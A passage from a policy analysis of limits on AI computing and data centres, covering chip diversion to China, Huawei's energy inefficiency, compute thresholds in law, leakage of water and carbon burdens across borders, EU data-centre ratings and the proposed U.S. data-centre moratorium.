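*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite the rules. That would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s, which need about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) each with their servers and networks, or about 1.8 million if they were as efficient as those at the newest American sites. Either figure exceeds Huawei's entire output for 2026, although the diverted chips arrived over several years.

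SemiAnalysis made that estimate, and outsiders cannot fully check it. If it is roughly right, comparisons of Huawei with Nvidia exaggerate China's shortage, because diversion has supplied as much computing as a year or two of domestic production.

### Electricity in place of better chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, which takes more electricity. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips and performs about 300 quadrillion operations a second, compared with 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system. It uses about four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Fanatical Futurist's *Huawei’s new AI accelerators smash Nvidia but are huge energy hogs* (2025) puts the Nvidia system's performance per watt at 2.3 times that of Huawei's.

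The ratio is similar at two operating data centres. The table compares the Horinger site with Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre in the world, using figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*. The last three rows are calculated from the rows above. The electricity row assumes constant use and a price of 5.6 cents per kWh, a recent price in parts of China where electricity is cheaper.

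| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Ascend 910C and 910B | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Computing (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.10 kW | 0.85 kW |
| Capital cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |
| Electricity per H100-equivalent, per year | $1,030 | $420 |

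Horinger has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing but 18 per cent of its power, so it uses about 2.5 times as much electricity per unit of computing. Without meter readings, Cottier and Bye estimated the power from the size and number of cooling units on the roofs. They estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales four months before each building opened, and took blurred, coloured fan blades in the satellite images as a sign that a building was running.

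The ratio is close to what Huawei's lag alone would produce. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers machines up to March 2025, found that performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because of newer chips. Epoch AI puts Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia, which at that rate amounts to a 2.4- to 3.2-fold difference in performance per watt. A country that cannot buy new chips therefore uses more energy for the same amount of computing.

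The gap may widen. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW by early 2028, or about 3.6 kW each. That figure overstates the power needed for some work, because H100-equivalents measure 8-bit arithmetic and the newer Ascend 950 is twice as fast with the 4-bit numbers that many models can use when answering questions. But Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the generation now at Colossus 2.

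Chinese local governments pay part of the extra power bill. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *China offers tech giants cheap power to boost domestic AI chips*, that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres with domestic chips, but not for those with foreign chips. At Horinger's efficiency, half-price power would cost about $515 a year per H100-equivalent, which nearly cancels the electricity-cost disadvantage against Nvidia. The subsidy does little to offset the higher price of the hardware, which adds about $47,000 per H100-equivalent in capital cost, compared with about $3,000 for the extra electricity over five years at full price.

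Such subsidies reward the substitution that a power limit would try to prevent. China has enough electricity for this because its grid is growing quickly. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes that growth as a possible way to narrow the gap with the United States.

If all of Huawei's 2026 chip output ran at Horinger's efficiency, it would draw about 1.85 GW, 1.1 GW more than the same computing on Colossus 2's chips. Over a year, the difference is 9.6 TWh, which would add about 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's factor for coal power. Actual emissions depend on the power supply, some of which is clean. *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* (Xie, 2026) cites a project in Ningxia that supplies data centres directly from 500 MW of solar panels, with 1.5 GW of wind power to follow. Removing the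 extra heat can also use water. Satellite images show evaporative cooling towers at Horinger, while Colossus 2 uses dry cooling.

### Training-compute thresholds in law

Some laws use the number of arithmetic operations in a training run to decide which AI models need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has to assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶. Neither law caps computing, but both place extra duties on developers who exceed the threshold.

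Export controls have not kept Chinese developers below these thresholds. If the chips at Horinger ran at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, the site could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. Huawei's software may not reach 40 per cent, but at 20 per cent the run would still take only about ten weeks. A country limited to a small fraction of its rival's computing can therefore still train individual models that regulators consider risky.

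Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between training computing and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. Developers know roughly how much computing they will use before training starts, so regulators can use that figure to choose which models to test, but Heim and Koessler think it should not determine which safeguards a model needs. The EU law partly addresses Hooker's criticism, because the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it.

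### Better algorithms, longer answers and distillation

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same performance with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. If the central rate continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. At the ends of the range, the same reduction would take about 17 or 47 months.

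A more recent article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), uses a similar rate in a scenario where the United States freezes every data centre not yet under construction. Power capacity would stop growing around 2028, but algorithms would still improve about threefold a year and the energy efficiency of chips about twofold. Together, these would multiply effective computing, which adjusts raw computing for better algorithms, by six each year, compared with 12 to 15 without the freeze.

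Six is probably too high. Reaching it would require operators to replace all their chips every year, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives an efficiency gain of 1.34 times rather than two, which would lower the result to four. Even so, AI capability could grow quickly under a strict power cap.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that much of the measured progress came from changes that help most at large scale, such as the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Small models improved far more slowly. If so, algorithmic progress helps a developer with a large cluster more than one with a few hundred chips, and a limit on computing remains more effective than the average rate of progress suggests.

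DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia's H800s, which had slower links between chips to comply with the first American controls. Its engineers rewrote their software to work around the slow links. The controls were not their only motive, since any developer benefits from cheaper training.

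Longer answers can also replace training. A model often does better without further training if it writes out more intermediate steps or tries a problem several times, and a training threshold does not count the computing this takes (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*).

Shifting work from training to use may raise total computing. Suppose two models each use 100 billion parameters per token. The first takes 10²⁶ operations to train. The second takes 10²⁵ and makes up the difference by writing 10,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000. Each of its answers takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ extra operations, so 50 billion answers cancel the savings from training. A service that gives a billion answers a day would reach that point in 50 days, and from then on its total electricity use would be higher than with the first model.

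Distillation trains one model on another's output. In its *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025), DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on examples produced with the much larger R1. The smaller model scored 72.6 per cent on a difficult American mathematics competition. Another 32-billion-parameter model, which learned by trial and error without R1's examples, scored 47 per cent. Training the smaller model on R1's examples took little computing because R1 had already done the learning that required much more. A regulator could also count the computing used to train the larger model, but a developer who copies another company's model may not know how much that was.

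### Environmental harm and AI capability

A government might limit computing to reduce environmental harm or to slow the growth of AI capability, and the same response to the limit can defeat one aim while serving the other.

| Response | Effect on environmental harm | Effect on the limit on Chinese capability |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips replace Nvidia chips | About 2.5 times the electricity per unit of computing | Recovers a small part of the lost computing |
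| Renting abroad | Moves the burden to the host country | Gives Chinese developers full use of the chips |
| Diversion | Moves the burden to China | Gives Chinese developers full use of the chips |
| Stockpiling | Mainly changes when factories make the parts | Delays the limit until stocks run out |
| More efficient software | Saves electricity, unless use grows | Raises capability without more chips |

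Export controls would be a poor way to reduce the industry's footprint. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a US sale to China of three million H200s, which are about as fast as H100s and have more memory. They would draw roughly 4 GW. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, blocking the sale moves that 4 GW to other countries, because other buyers take the chips, just as they would if a county refused to host them. If half of Huawei's 2026 output would not have been made without the block, those chips add about 0.9 GW. The leakage rate for electricity would then be about 120 per cent.

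For an American official who wants to slow Chinese AI, moving the 4 GW is the purpose of the rule. Only the computing that Chinese developers recover counts as leakage. They recover fewer than half a million H100-equivalents through Huawei's extra 0.9 GW, about 15 per cent of the three million blocked.

More efficient software helps a government that wants to use less electricity per answer, although growth in use has so far outrun the saving. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But better algorithms gradually make any fixed limit on computing ineffective for a government that wants to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability.

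A government that only wants to stay ahead loses less, because its own developers can use the same algorithms. A 25-fold gap in computing then amounts to a delay. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the trailing country adds no chips, it reaches the leader's present level in about 2.9 years. If its computing also grows 3.3-fold a year, it takes about 1.4 years. China's real delay is probably shorter, because it also has access to rented, licensed and diverted Nvidia chips, and distillation lets its developers learn from models that took far more computing to train.

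## How limits can be written so that they reduce the total

American controls on AI chips are hard to get round partly because they also cover memory and the machines that make chips. Most limits on data centres, by contrast, block one response and leave several others open. A government can estimate how much this matters before it adopts a rule.

### A test to run before adopting a rule

Suppose a rule keeps some computing out of a county or country, and a share s of that computing moves to places that cause r times as much pollution for the same work. As a fraction of the apparent saving, the net cut is:

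Net cut = 1 − s × r

The leakage rate for that pollutant is s × r. If s is 0.4 and r is 1.5, the leakage rate is 0.6, so 40 per cent of the rule's apparent saving remains. If r is 2.5, none remains, and if the destinations are dirtier still, total pollution rises.

A rule reduces the total only if s, the share of the displaced computing that reappears elsewhere, is below 1 ÷ r, where r is the burden per unit of computing in the new location divided by that in the old one. Nobody knows s in advance, but r is easier to estimate. For example, Johor's grid emits on average at least 1.75 times as much carbon per kWh as Singapore's, so a pause in Singapore cuts carbon emissions only if less than 57 per cent of the computing it turns away reappears in Johor.

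The choice of emission factor can reverse the answer. For a move from PJM to the western American grid, r is about 0.57 with average emissions but 1.0 with marginal emissions. Marginal emissions are the better guide for a new data centre's first few years.

### Separate accounts for water and carbon

The formula covers one pollutant at a time, and it leaves out computing that stays in the same place but switches to another resource. A fuller test counts local use and use elsewhere separately for each resource.

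Suppose a developer plans a 100 MW site with cooling towers, like the one in the engineering example, and the county then bans evaporative cooling. The developer builds 60 per cent of the capacity in the county with dry cooling and the other 40 per cent in a place that allows towers, where the grid emits 1.5 times as much carbon per kWh as the county's. Power plants in both places consume 1.29 litres of water per kWh.

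| Annual total | Without the ban | With the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water in the county (million litres) | 1,051 | 0 | −1,051 |
| Cooling water elsewhere (million litres) | 0 | 421 | +421 |
| Water at power plants (million litres) | 1,232 | 1,306 | +74 |
| Carbon dioxide (tonnes) | 317,000 | 400,000 | +83,000 |

In the table, the ban cuts total water use by 24 per cent but raises carbon emissions by 26 per cent, adding about 150 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each cubic metre of water saved. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a government values water relative to carbon. A government that would pay $100 to avoid a tonne of carbon should adopt the ban only if it values a cubic metre of water at more than about $15. If all the computing stayed in the county, the threshold would be about $3.50.

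### Which sites and resources to count

Each way of writing a limit closes off some responses and leaves others open.

| Design choice | Response it closes off | Response it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One limit for all of a company's sites | Moving work within the company | Customers switching to a competitor |
| Adding up linked sites | Splitting a project to stay under a threshold | Building separate sites far apart |
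| Counting indirect water | Saving water on site by using more at power plants | Buying certificates for low-water electricity |
| Counting on-site generation | Replacing grid power with gas turbines | Building elsewhere |
| Joint limits on water, power and emissions | Replacing one limited resource with another | Building elsewhere |
| An absolute cap | Growth at the sites it covers | Building elsewhere |
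| A peak limit | Very heavy use on the hottest days | High use for the rest of the year |
| A price | None completely | Paying the charge and carrying on |

A limit on a company's total use removes the company's reason to move work between its sites. Chen and colleagues simulated a group-level rule of this kind for China. A county cannot limit sites outside its borders, so a company-wide limit suits a state or a country. The regulator also needs ownership records and has to decide whether a leased building counts towards the landlord's total or the tenant's.

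The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, treats buildings on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" as one data centre if the same company, or companies under common control, own or operate them. Two adjacent 45 MW halls with the same owner would count as 90 MW. The bill does not define "otherwise connected", so a court might have to decide whether a fibre-optic cable between two distant campuses is enough. The bill's 20 MW threshold applies only to sites with high-powered racks or liquid cooling, which excludes many ordinary data centres. The bill also covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its size, but does not define that phrase either.

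Counting indirect water reduces the credit an operator gets for dry cooling. If the 100 MW site switches from towers to dry cooling and stays where it is, its cooling water falls to zero but its total water use falls by only 41 per cent. Under a limit on the total, the operator would also get credit for using electricity from wind farms, which consume almost no water. Such a limit is more complex to apply, because regulators need a water factor for each grid and have to decide how to treat evaporation from hydropower reservoirs.

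On-site generation is easier to count because the fuel passes through a meter at the site. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, would make data centres include energy from their own fossil-fuel generators in their total and also report it separately. A power limit that counted energy this way would give an operator no reason to switch from grid power to gas turbines.

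The GRID Act, a bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make data centres bring their own power source so that other customers' bills do not rise, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Without a limit on emissions as well, a rule like this would probably lead to more on-site gas generation.

### Europe's joint standards for energy and water

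The European Union is the largest market to consider limiting several resources together. Data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must already report their energy and water use each year. On 21 September 2026 the Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), giving the European Parliament and the member states two months to object. The scheme grades each site from A to G on power usage effectiveness (PUE) and, separately, on water usage effectiveness (WUE). According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), which describes the July draft, the scheme sets no minimum performance and the first labels are expected by 15 August 2027.

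The EU may later set minimum standards for data centres. According to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a public consultation ends on 14 December and the Commission plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, reports the thresholds under discussion and expects them to become binding in that same quarter. That looks too early, because the Commission will only just have proposed the law.

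| | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1.15 or less | 0.1 or less |
| Class G | Above 1.9 | Above 1.0 |
| Possible minimum for existing sites, 2030 | Below 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Possible minimum for new sites | Below 1.3 as designed, below 1.4 within three years | 0.4 by 2030 |
| The 100 MW example with cooling towers | 1.09 | 1.2 |
| The same site with dry cooling | 1.20 | 0 |

The European WUE counts fresh water entering the site rather than water consumed, so the site with towers would score even worse than 1.2.

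Technology companies object that the water grade will push operators towards cooling that uses more energy, as Peters (2026) argues for the trade association CCIA Europe in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*. The example supports this objection, because switching to dry cooling would raise the site's water grade from G to A and lower its energy grade only from A to B, even though it would use 10 per cent more electricity.

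A joint minimum standard for energy and water would limit that effect. The site passes both tests with dry cooling but fails the water test with cooling towers. Dry cooling never pushed PUE above 1.19 in the liquid-cooling simulations, so the proposed ceiling of 1.3 would allow it in nearly every climate. An older site would find the standards harder to meet. If its PUE is already 1.4 and dry cooling adds 10 per cent, it reaches 1.54 and fails the energy test, so its owner would have to replace more of the cooling system.

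CCIA Europe also warns that the scheme could push investment out of the EU, but it gives no estimate. The cost of dry cooling alone is unlikely to have that effect. If electricity is 7 per cent of a data centre's total cost, using 10 per cent more of it raises the total by 0.7 per cent.

The association's complaint about geography is stronger. A site in Finland and one in southern Spain get the same water grade for the same WUE, although water is usually scarcer in southern Spain. The March draft required each label to come with a document explaining local water stress and the trade-off between PUE and WUE, but this would not change the grade.

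### Absolute caps or intensity standards

PUE and WUE are ratios, so Europe's total energy and water use can grow even if both measures improve. The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) reports that capacity should rise from 12 GW in 2025 to 28 GW in 2030. If sites are equally busy in both years, the average WUE must fall by 57 per cent to keep water use level. An average of 0.4 in 2030 would therefore reduce total water use only if the 2025 average was above 0.93.

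The Commission wants to triple data centre capacity over the next five to seven years, and its executive vice-president Teresa Ribera has promised that this "cannot mean tripling the pressure on our grids". Better PUE cannot offset that much growth. If computing tripled while the average PUE improved from 1.5 to 1.3, electricity use would still be 2.6 times as high.

An absolute cap would limit the total, but it has drawbacks that an intensity standard does not. Someone has to divide the allowance between existing and new sites, and if existing sites keep all of it, newcomers have to build elsewhere. In a growing industry, a tight cap also gives operators a stronger reason to use more of a substitute, as in the water and electricity example. An absolute cap makes most sense for a resource with a physical limit, such as an aquifer or a river in a dry summer. An intensity standard is better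 for making new buildings efficient when a government has already decided that it wants more of them.

### Peak limits

An annual limit does little to protect a town's pipes. The capacity requested for the Wisconsin data centre would let it draw its expected annual water use in 12 days, so it could meet a strict annual limit and still strain the supply in a heatwave.

A daily limit on water use protects the pipes but may not protect the aquifer, since a site with cooling towers draws water all year. It also makes operators run chillers on the hottest afternoons, when the grid is often short of power. Before choosing a daily limit, a regulator needs to know whether the town's waterworks or its power supply would fail first. A storage tank filled over several cooler days can reduce peak water demand without adding to peak electricity demand.

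### Prices in place of caps

A charge on water lets operators use it where it is most valuable to them and save it where saving is cheap. For the 100 MW site, dry cooling takes 96 GWh more electricity a year. At 8 cents per kWh, that costs $7.7 million, or about $7.30 for each cubic metre of cooling water saved, excluding any difference in equipment costs. If water costs less than that, the operator will probably keep the cooling towers and pay for the water. At $5 a cubic metre, the water bill would be $5.3 million a year, or 0.6 per cent of the roughly $850 million that a site of this size costs each year, based on Epoch AI's figures.

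A price could therefore change how data centres cool their servers, but it would have to be very high to change how much computing they do. It also doesn't guarantee that water use will stay below a set amount, which is a serious weakness if the aquifer is close to failing. Its main advantage is that a government can charge for several kinds of harm at once. In the model of China's coal plants, this worked better than a single charge.

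Prices are also easier to extend across a border. Fowlie, Petersen and Reguant (2021), in *Border Carbon Adjustments When Carbon Intensity Varies across Producers*, point out that a carbon price gives a government a clear basis for charging imports, because domestic producers pay a known amount per ton. A performance standard has no such payment, so an equivalent charge is much harder to work out.

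### Charging for pollution across a border

A border adjustment makes importers pay for pollution that the government would have charged for at home. The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has applied since January 2026 to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price tied to EU ETS permits, and can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. If making a tonne of steel causes 2 tonnes of emissions, the European price is €80 per tonne of emissions and the producer has already paid €30 per tonne of emissions, the importer will owe €100 once the charge is fully phased in.

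The mechanism does not cover computing, so a European company can use an AI model that runs on coal power in another country and pay nothing at the border.

California's treatment of imported electricity is a closer guide to the problems a charge on computing might face. Since 2013, companies that bring power into the state have needed carbon permits for it, as power plants in the state do. The state assumes that imports emit 0.428 tonnes per megawatt-hour unless the importer can show a cleaner source. At $17 a tonne, permits add about $7.30 to the cost of a megawatt-hour at the default rate and nothing to the cost of imported hydropower.

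This difference encourages resource shuffling, relabelling clean supply without changing what any plant produces. Suppose a utility outside California owns a coal plant and a hydropower plant of equal size, and has been selling the coal power to California. It now sells California the hydropower and supplies its own customers with the coal power. California's recorded emissions from these imports fall to zero, but both plants run as before.

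Fowlie and colleagues simulated the western American grid in 2019 to see how much this could matter. The table gives their results in tons of carbon dioxide per hour.

| Rule | Emissions across the western grid | Emissions attributed to California |
|---|---|---|
| Every western producer pays | 19,460 | 7,310 |
| All imports pay the default rate | 27,210 | 7,530 |
| Importers can show a cleaner source (California's design) | 27,890 | 2,810 |
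| What happened in 2019 | 25,520 | 4,560 |

In the simulation, California's design had no effect on leakage. Emissions across the grid were the same as if importers had paid nothing, although the state's own accounts looked very good. Charging every import the default rate achieved only 8 per cent of the cut that complete regulation would have. A higher default would have worked better, since the plants that respond to extra demand in some neighbouring regions emit more than 0.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour. But it would have overcharged clean producers, who could have challenged it as discrimination.

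Actual emissions in 2019 were 8 per cent lower than the simulation predicted. Detailed rules about which imports qualify as clean may have limited shuffling, as Fowlie and colleagues suggest, or the model may have left out constraints on how plants run.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California’s cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, simulated a leakage rate of 96 per cent in 2013 and 83 per cent in 2016. Their comparison of western power plants with similar ones elsewhere in the country gave plausible ranges of 41 to 218 per cent for 2013 and 17 to 177 per cent for 2016. These ranges are evidence of some leakage, but its size remains very uncertain.

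A ban on shuffling would help if a regulator could enforce it. In a model by Caron, Rausch and Winchester (2015), leakage was 45 per cent when California left imported electricity out of its cap, and 9 per cent when it included imports and banned shuffling. The state began with a flat ban. *Leakage in California's Carbon Market* (Cullenward, 2014) describes how it then exempted a broad series of activities, because regulators could not easily tell shuffling from an ordinary change of supplier.

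The regulator, the California Air Resources Board, denies that shuffling has happened. Its *Resource Shuffling FAQ* argues that two-thirds of the coal capacity once contracted to California has closed. Closing a plant cuts emissions, so this is better evidence than a change of contract. But cheap gas was closing coal plants across the country in the same years, and the closures do not show who bought the output of the plants that stayed open.

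A cloud company could shuffle computing more easily than a utility can shuffle electricity. If California charged for the emissions behind each AI answer, the company could serve Californians from a site that runs on hydropower and everyone else from sites that run on coal. Charging for the average emissions of all the company's sites would prevent this, though Californians could still switch to cleaner companies while customers elsewhere used dirtier ones.

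### Green certificates

European data centres can already relabel their electricity in a similar way. Renewable plants sell a certificate, called a guarantee of origin, for each megawatt-hour they generate, and the buyer can claim that electricity as its own. Mereu explains that under the new rating scheme, a site that runs on coal or gas power at night can still look green if it buys enough certificates over the year.

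In March the European Commission proposed that certificates should match a data centre's consumption in 15-minute periods, where such certificates exist, and come from plants in the same electricity market zone that are no more than ten years old. By July, according to Linklaters, the basic indicator no longer required time matching and accepted power from any connected zone. The label has a separate, stricter indicator for new and time-matched supply.

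The weakness matters more if it carries over to the minimum standards, which may require data centres to use 100 per cent renewable energy by 2030. Operators could meet that target by buying certificates from existing wind farms and hydropower dams, without any plant changing its output. Ireland's rule also uses annual totals, but it requires the largest sites to buy from new projects.

### A national moratorium with an export ban

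The Sanders bill deals with leakage by limiting chip exports instead of charging for imports. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres throughout the United States. From the same day, it would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. The ban would also cover exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal approval before AI products are released, share the industry's gains with workers and let affected communities reject a data centre. They would also have to ensure that new sites did not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. Probably no country has laws comparable to all of these, so the export ban would at first apply almost everywhere.

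The export ban would make the moratorium effective. Without it, most of the chips that American data centres could not install would go to other countries, and the leakage rate for computing would be close to 100 per cent. With it, other countries would have to rely on chips they already had, chips obtained in breach of the rules and chips from suppliers outside American control. Even if Huawei doubled its production, it could replace only a small part of the loss. Over a decade, however, the ban would give many governments a strong reason to build their own chip industries. It is also unclear how well the ban would cover chips made in Taiwan, because the bill relies on definitions in existing export law.

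Banning upgrades could make existing data centres use more energy than necessary, because operators could not replace old chips with more efficient ones. The bill does not define "upgrading", so the ban might also prevent operators from replacing cooling towers with dry coolers or installing cleaner generators. An exception for changes that reduce water use or emissions without adding computing would solve this.

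The bill requires that a new data centre not "exacerbate the threat of climate change or harm the environment", but it sets no numerical limits on water, power or emissions. A strict reading of that condition would rule out almost any site, and a loose one might let a developer comply by using certificates. Congress would have to decide in the later laws how strict the condition is.

Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill. Congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker, lists no progress in the Senate since the bill's introduction on 25 March (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine co-sponsors, all Democrats (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). In March, Noor thought the bill was highly unlikely to pass the Senate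 (*Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

The bill's prospects have improved since Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of current and incoming House members called for its passage on 17 November. Hawley, a Republican, has also called for a moratorium. But the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so supporters will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who wants more data centres, could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

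### Meters, disclosure and the location of chips

Regulators cannot apply the net-effect test without knowing what each site uses. Europe has the most ambitious reporting system, but at least half the sites are missing from it, according to two sources that disagree on the details. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* reports that about 770 sites, or 36 per cent of those eligible, took part in the Commission's 2025 assessment. Mereu instead says that 770 sites have to report and that only half did so in 2026.

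The public sees even less, because a confidentiality clause covers the figures for individual data centres. Investigate Europe's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* found that industry had pushed for the clause. In May, 35 members of the European Parliament called it unlawful and asked the Commission to remove it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The new labels will be public, but they will show grades instead of total quantities. A neighbour of a site graded G for water will know that the site takes in more than 1 litre per kWh, but will have to guess the total from its size category.

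The Sanders bill would require much more. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's water use, energy use, wastewater and greenhouse gas emissions, both on and off the site. It could inspect sites and issue subpoenas to check the figures. The required figures do not include the water used to generate the centres' electricity, so the reports would still miss part of the burden that moves to power plants when data centres use less water for cooling. They also leave out peak daily water use, which matters most to a town's waterworks.

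Good metering costs little compared with a data centre. Separate meters for cooling water, grid electricity and on-site generation would show whether an operator had replaced one with another, and daily readings would show peak use. The regulator also needs readings from before the rule took effect to measure the rule's effect.

Measuring relocation requires knowing where the chips go. Sales records show the first buyer, but chips can move afterwards. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. The method can distinguish Oregon from Malaysia but not one county from the next, and it works only if the owner cannot copy the chip's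 secret key to another machine. Building permits, power connections and satellite images are more useful for measuring relocation under a county's rule.

With such records, a government could see where a company's new chips went after a limit took effect. Comparing that with the company's earlier plans would give a much better estimate of s than any of the studies of factories or power plants.

### The case for local limits

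A town can limit water use to protect its own aquifer without having to show that the limit reduces the world's total, because its residents depend on that water and a developer can choose among many sites. In the example of the 100 MW data centre, the county keeps all 1,051 million litres, whatever happens elsewhere. The extra carbon emissions do real harm, but a town council has no power over distant grids. The governments that regulate power plants are better placed to deal with those emissions.

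Even so, the council should check for local substitutes, such as a private well into the same aquifer or gas turbines upwind of the town.

Moving water use to a wetter basin can reduce the burden on rivers even if every litre moves. Akinade and colleagues' figures put r at about 0.0005 for a move from Arizona's Salt River to the Missouri during a drought, if r is measured in shares of a river's available flow instead of litres. The net-effect test then gives almost the full saving, even when s is 1.

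Broad rules also take longer to introduce. The EU revised its energy-efficiency law in 2023, required reporting from 2024, and may not have minimum standards in force until 2030. By contrast, Tucson's council blocked city water for Project Blue in a single vote. If a government waits for a complete rule, developers may already have built most of the data centres it wanted to influence, and these will run for decades.

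A partial rule can lead to a broader one. Johor began rejecting data centres after it had taken in some of Singapore's demand, and Australia eventually added groundwater limits to its cap on river water. But companies that receive generous allowances under the first rule have a reason to resist a second. A local limit is easier to extend if it uses the same definitions and meters as its neighbours' rules, and if it has a review date when the council can compare how much resource use the limit prevented with how much it shifted elsewhere.

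The defence is weakest for limits meant to cut carbon emissions, because turning away a data centre lowers total emissions only if s × r is below 1.
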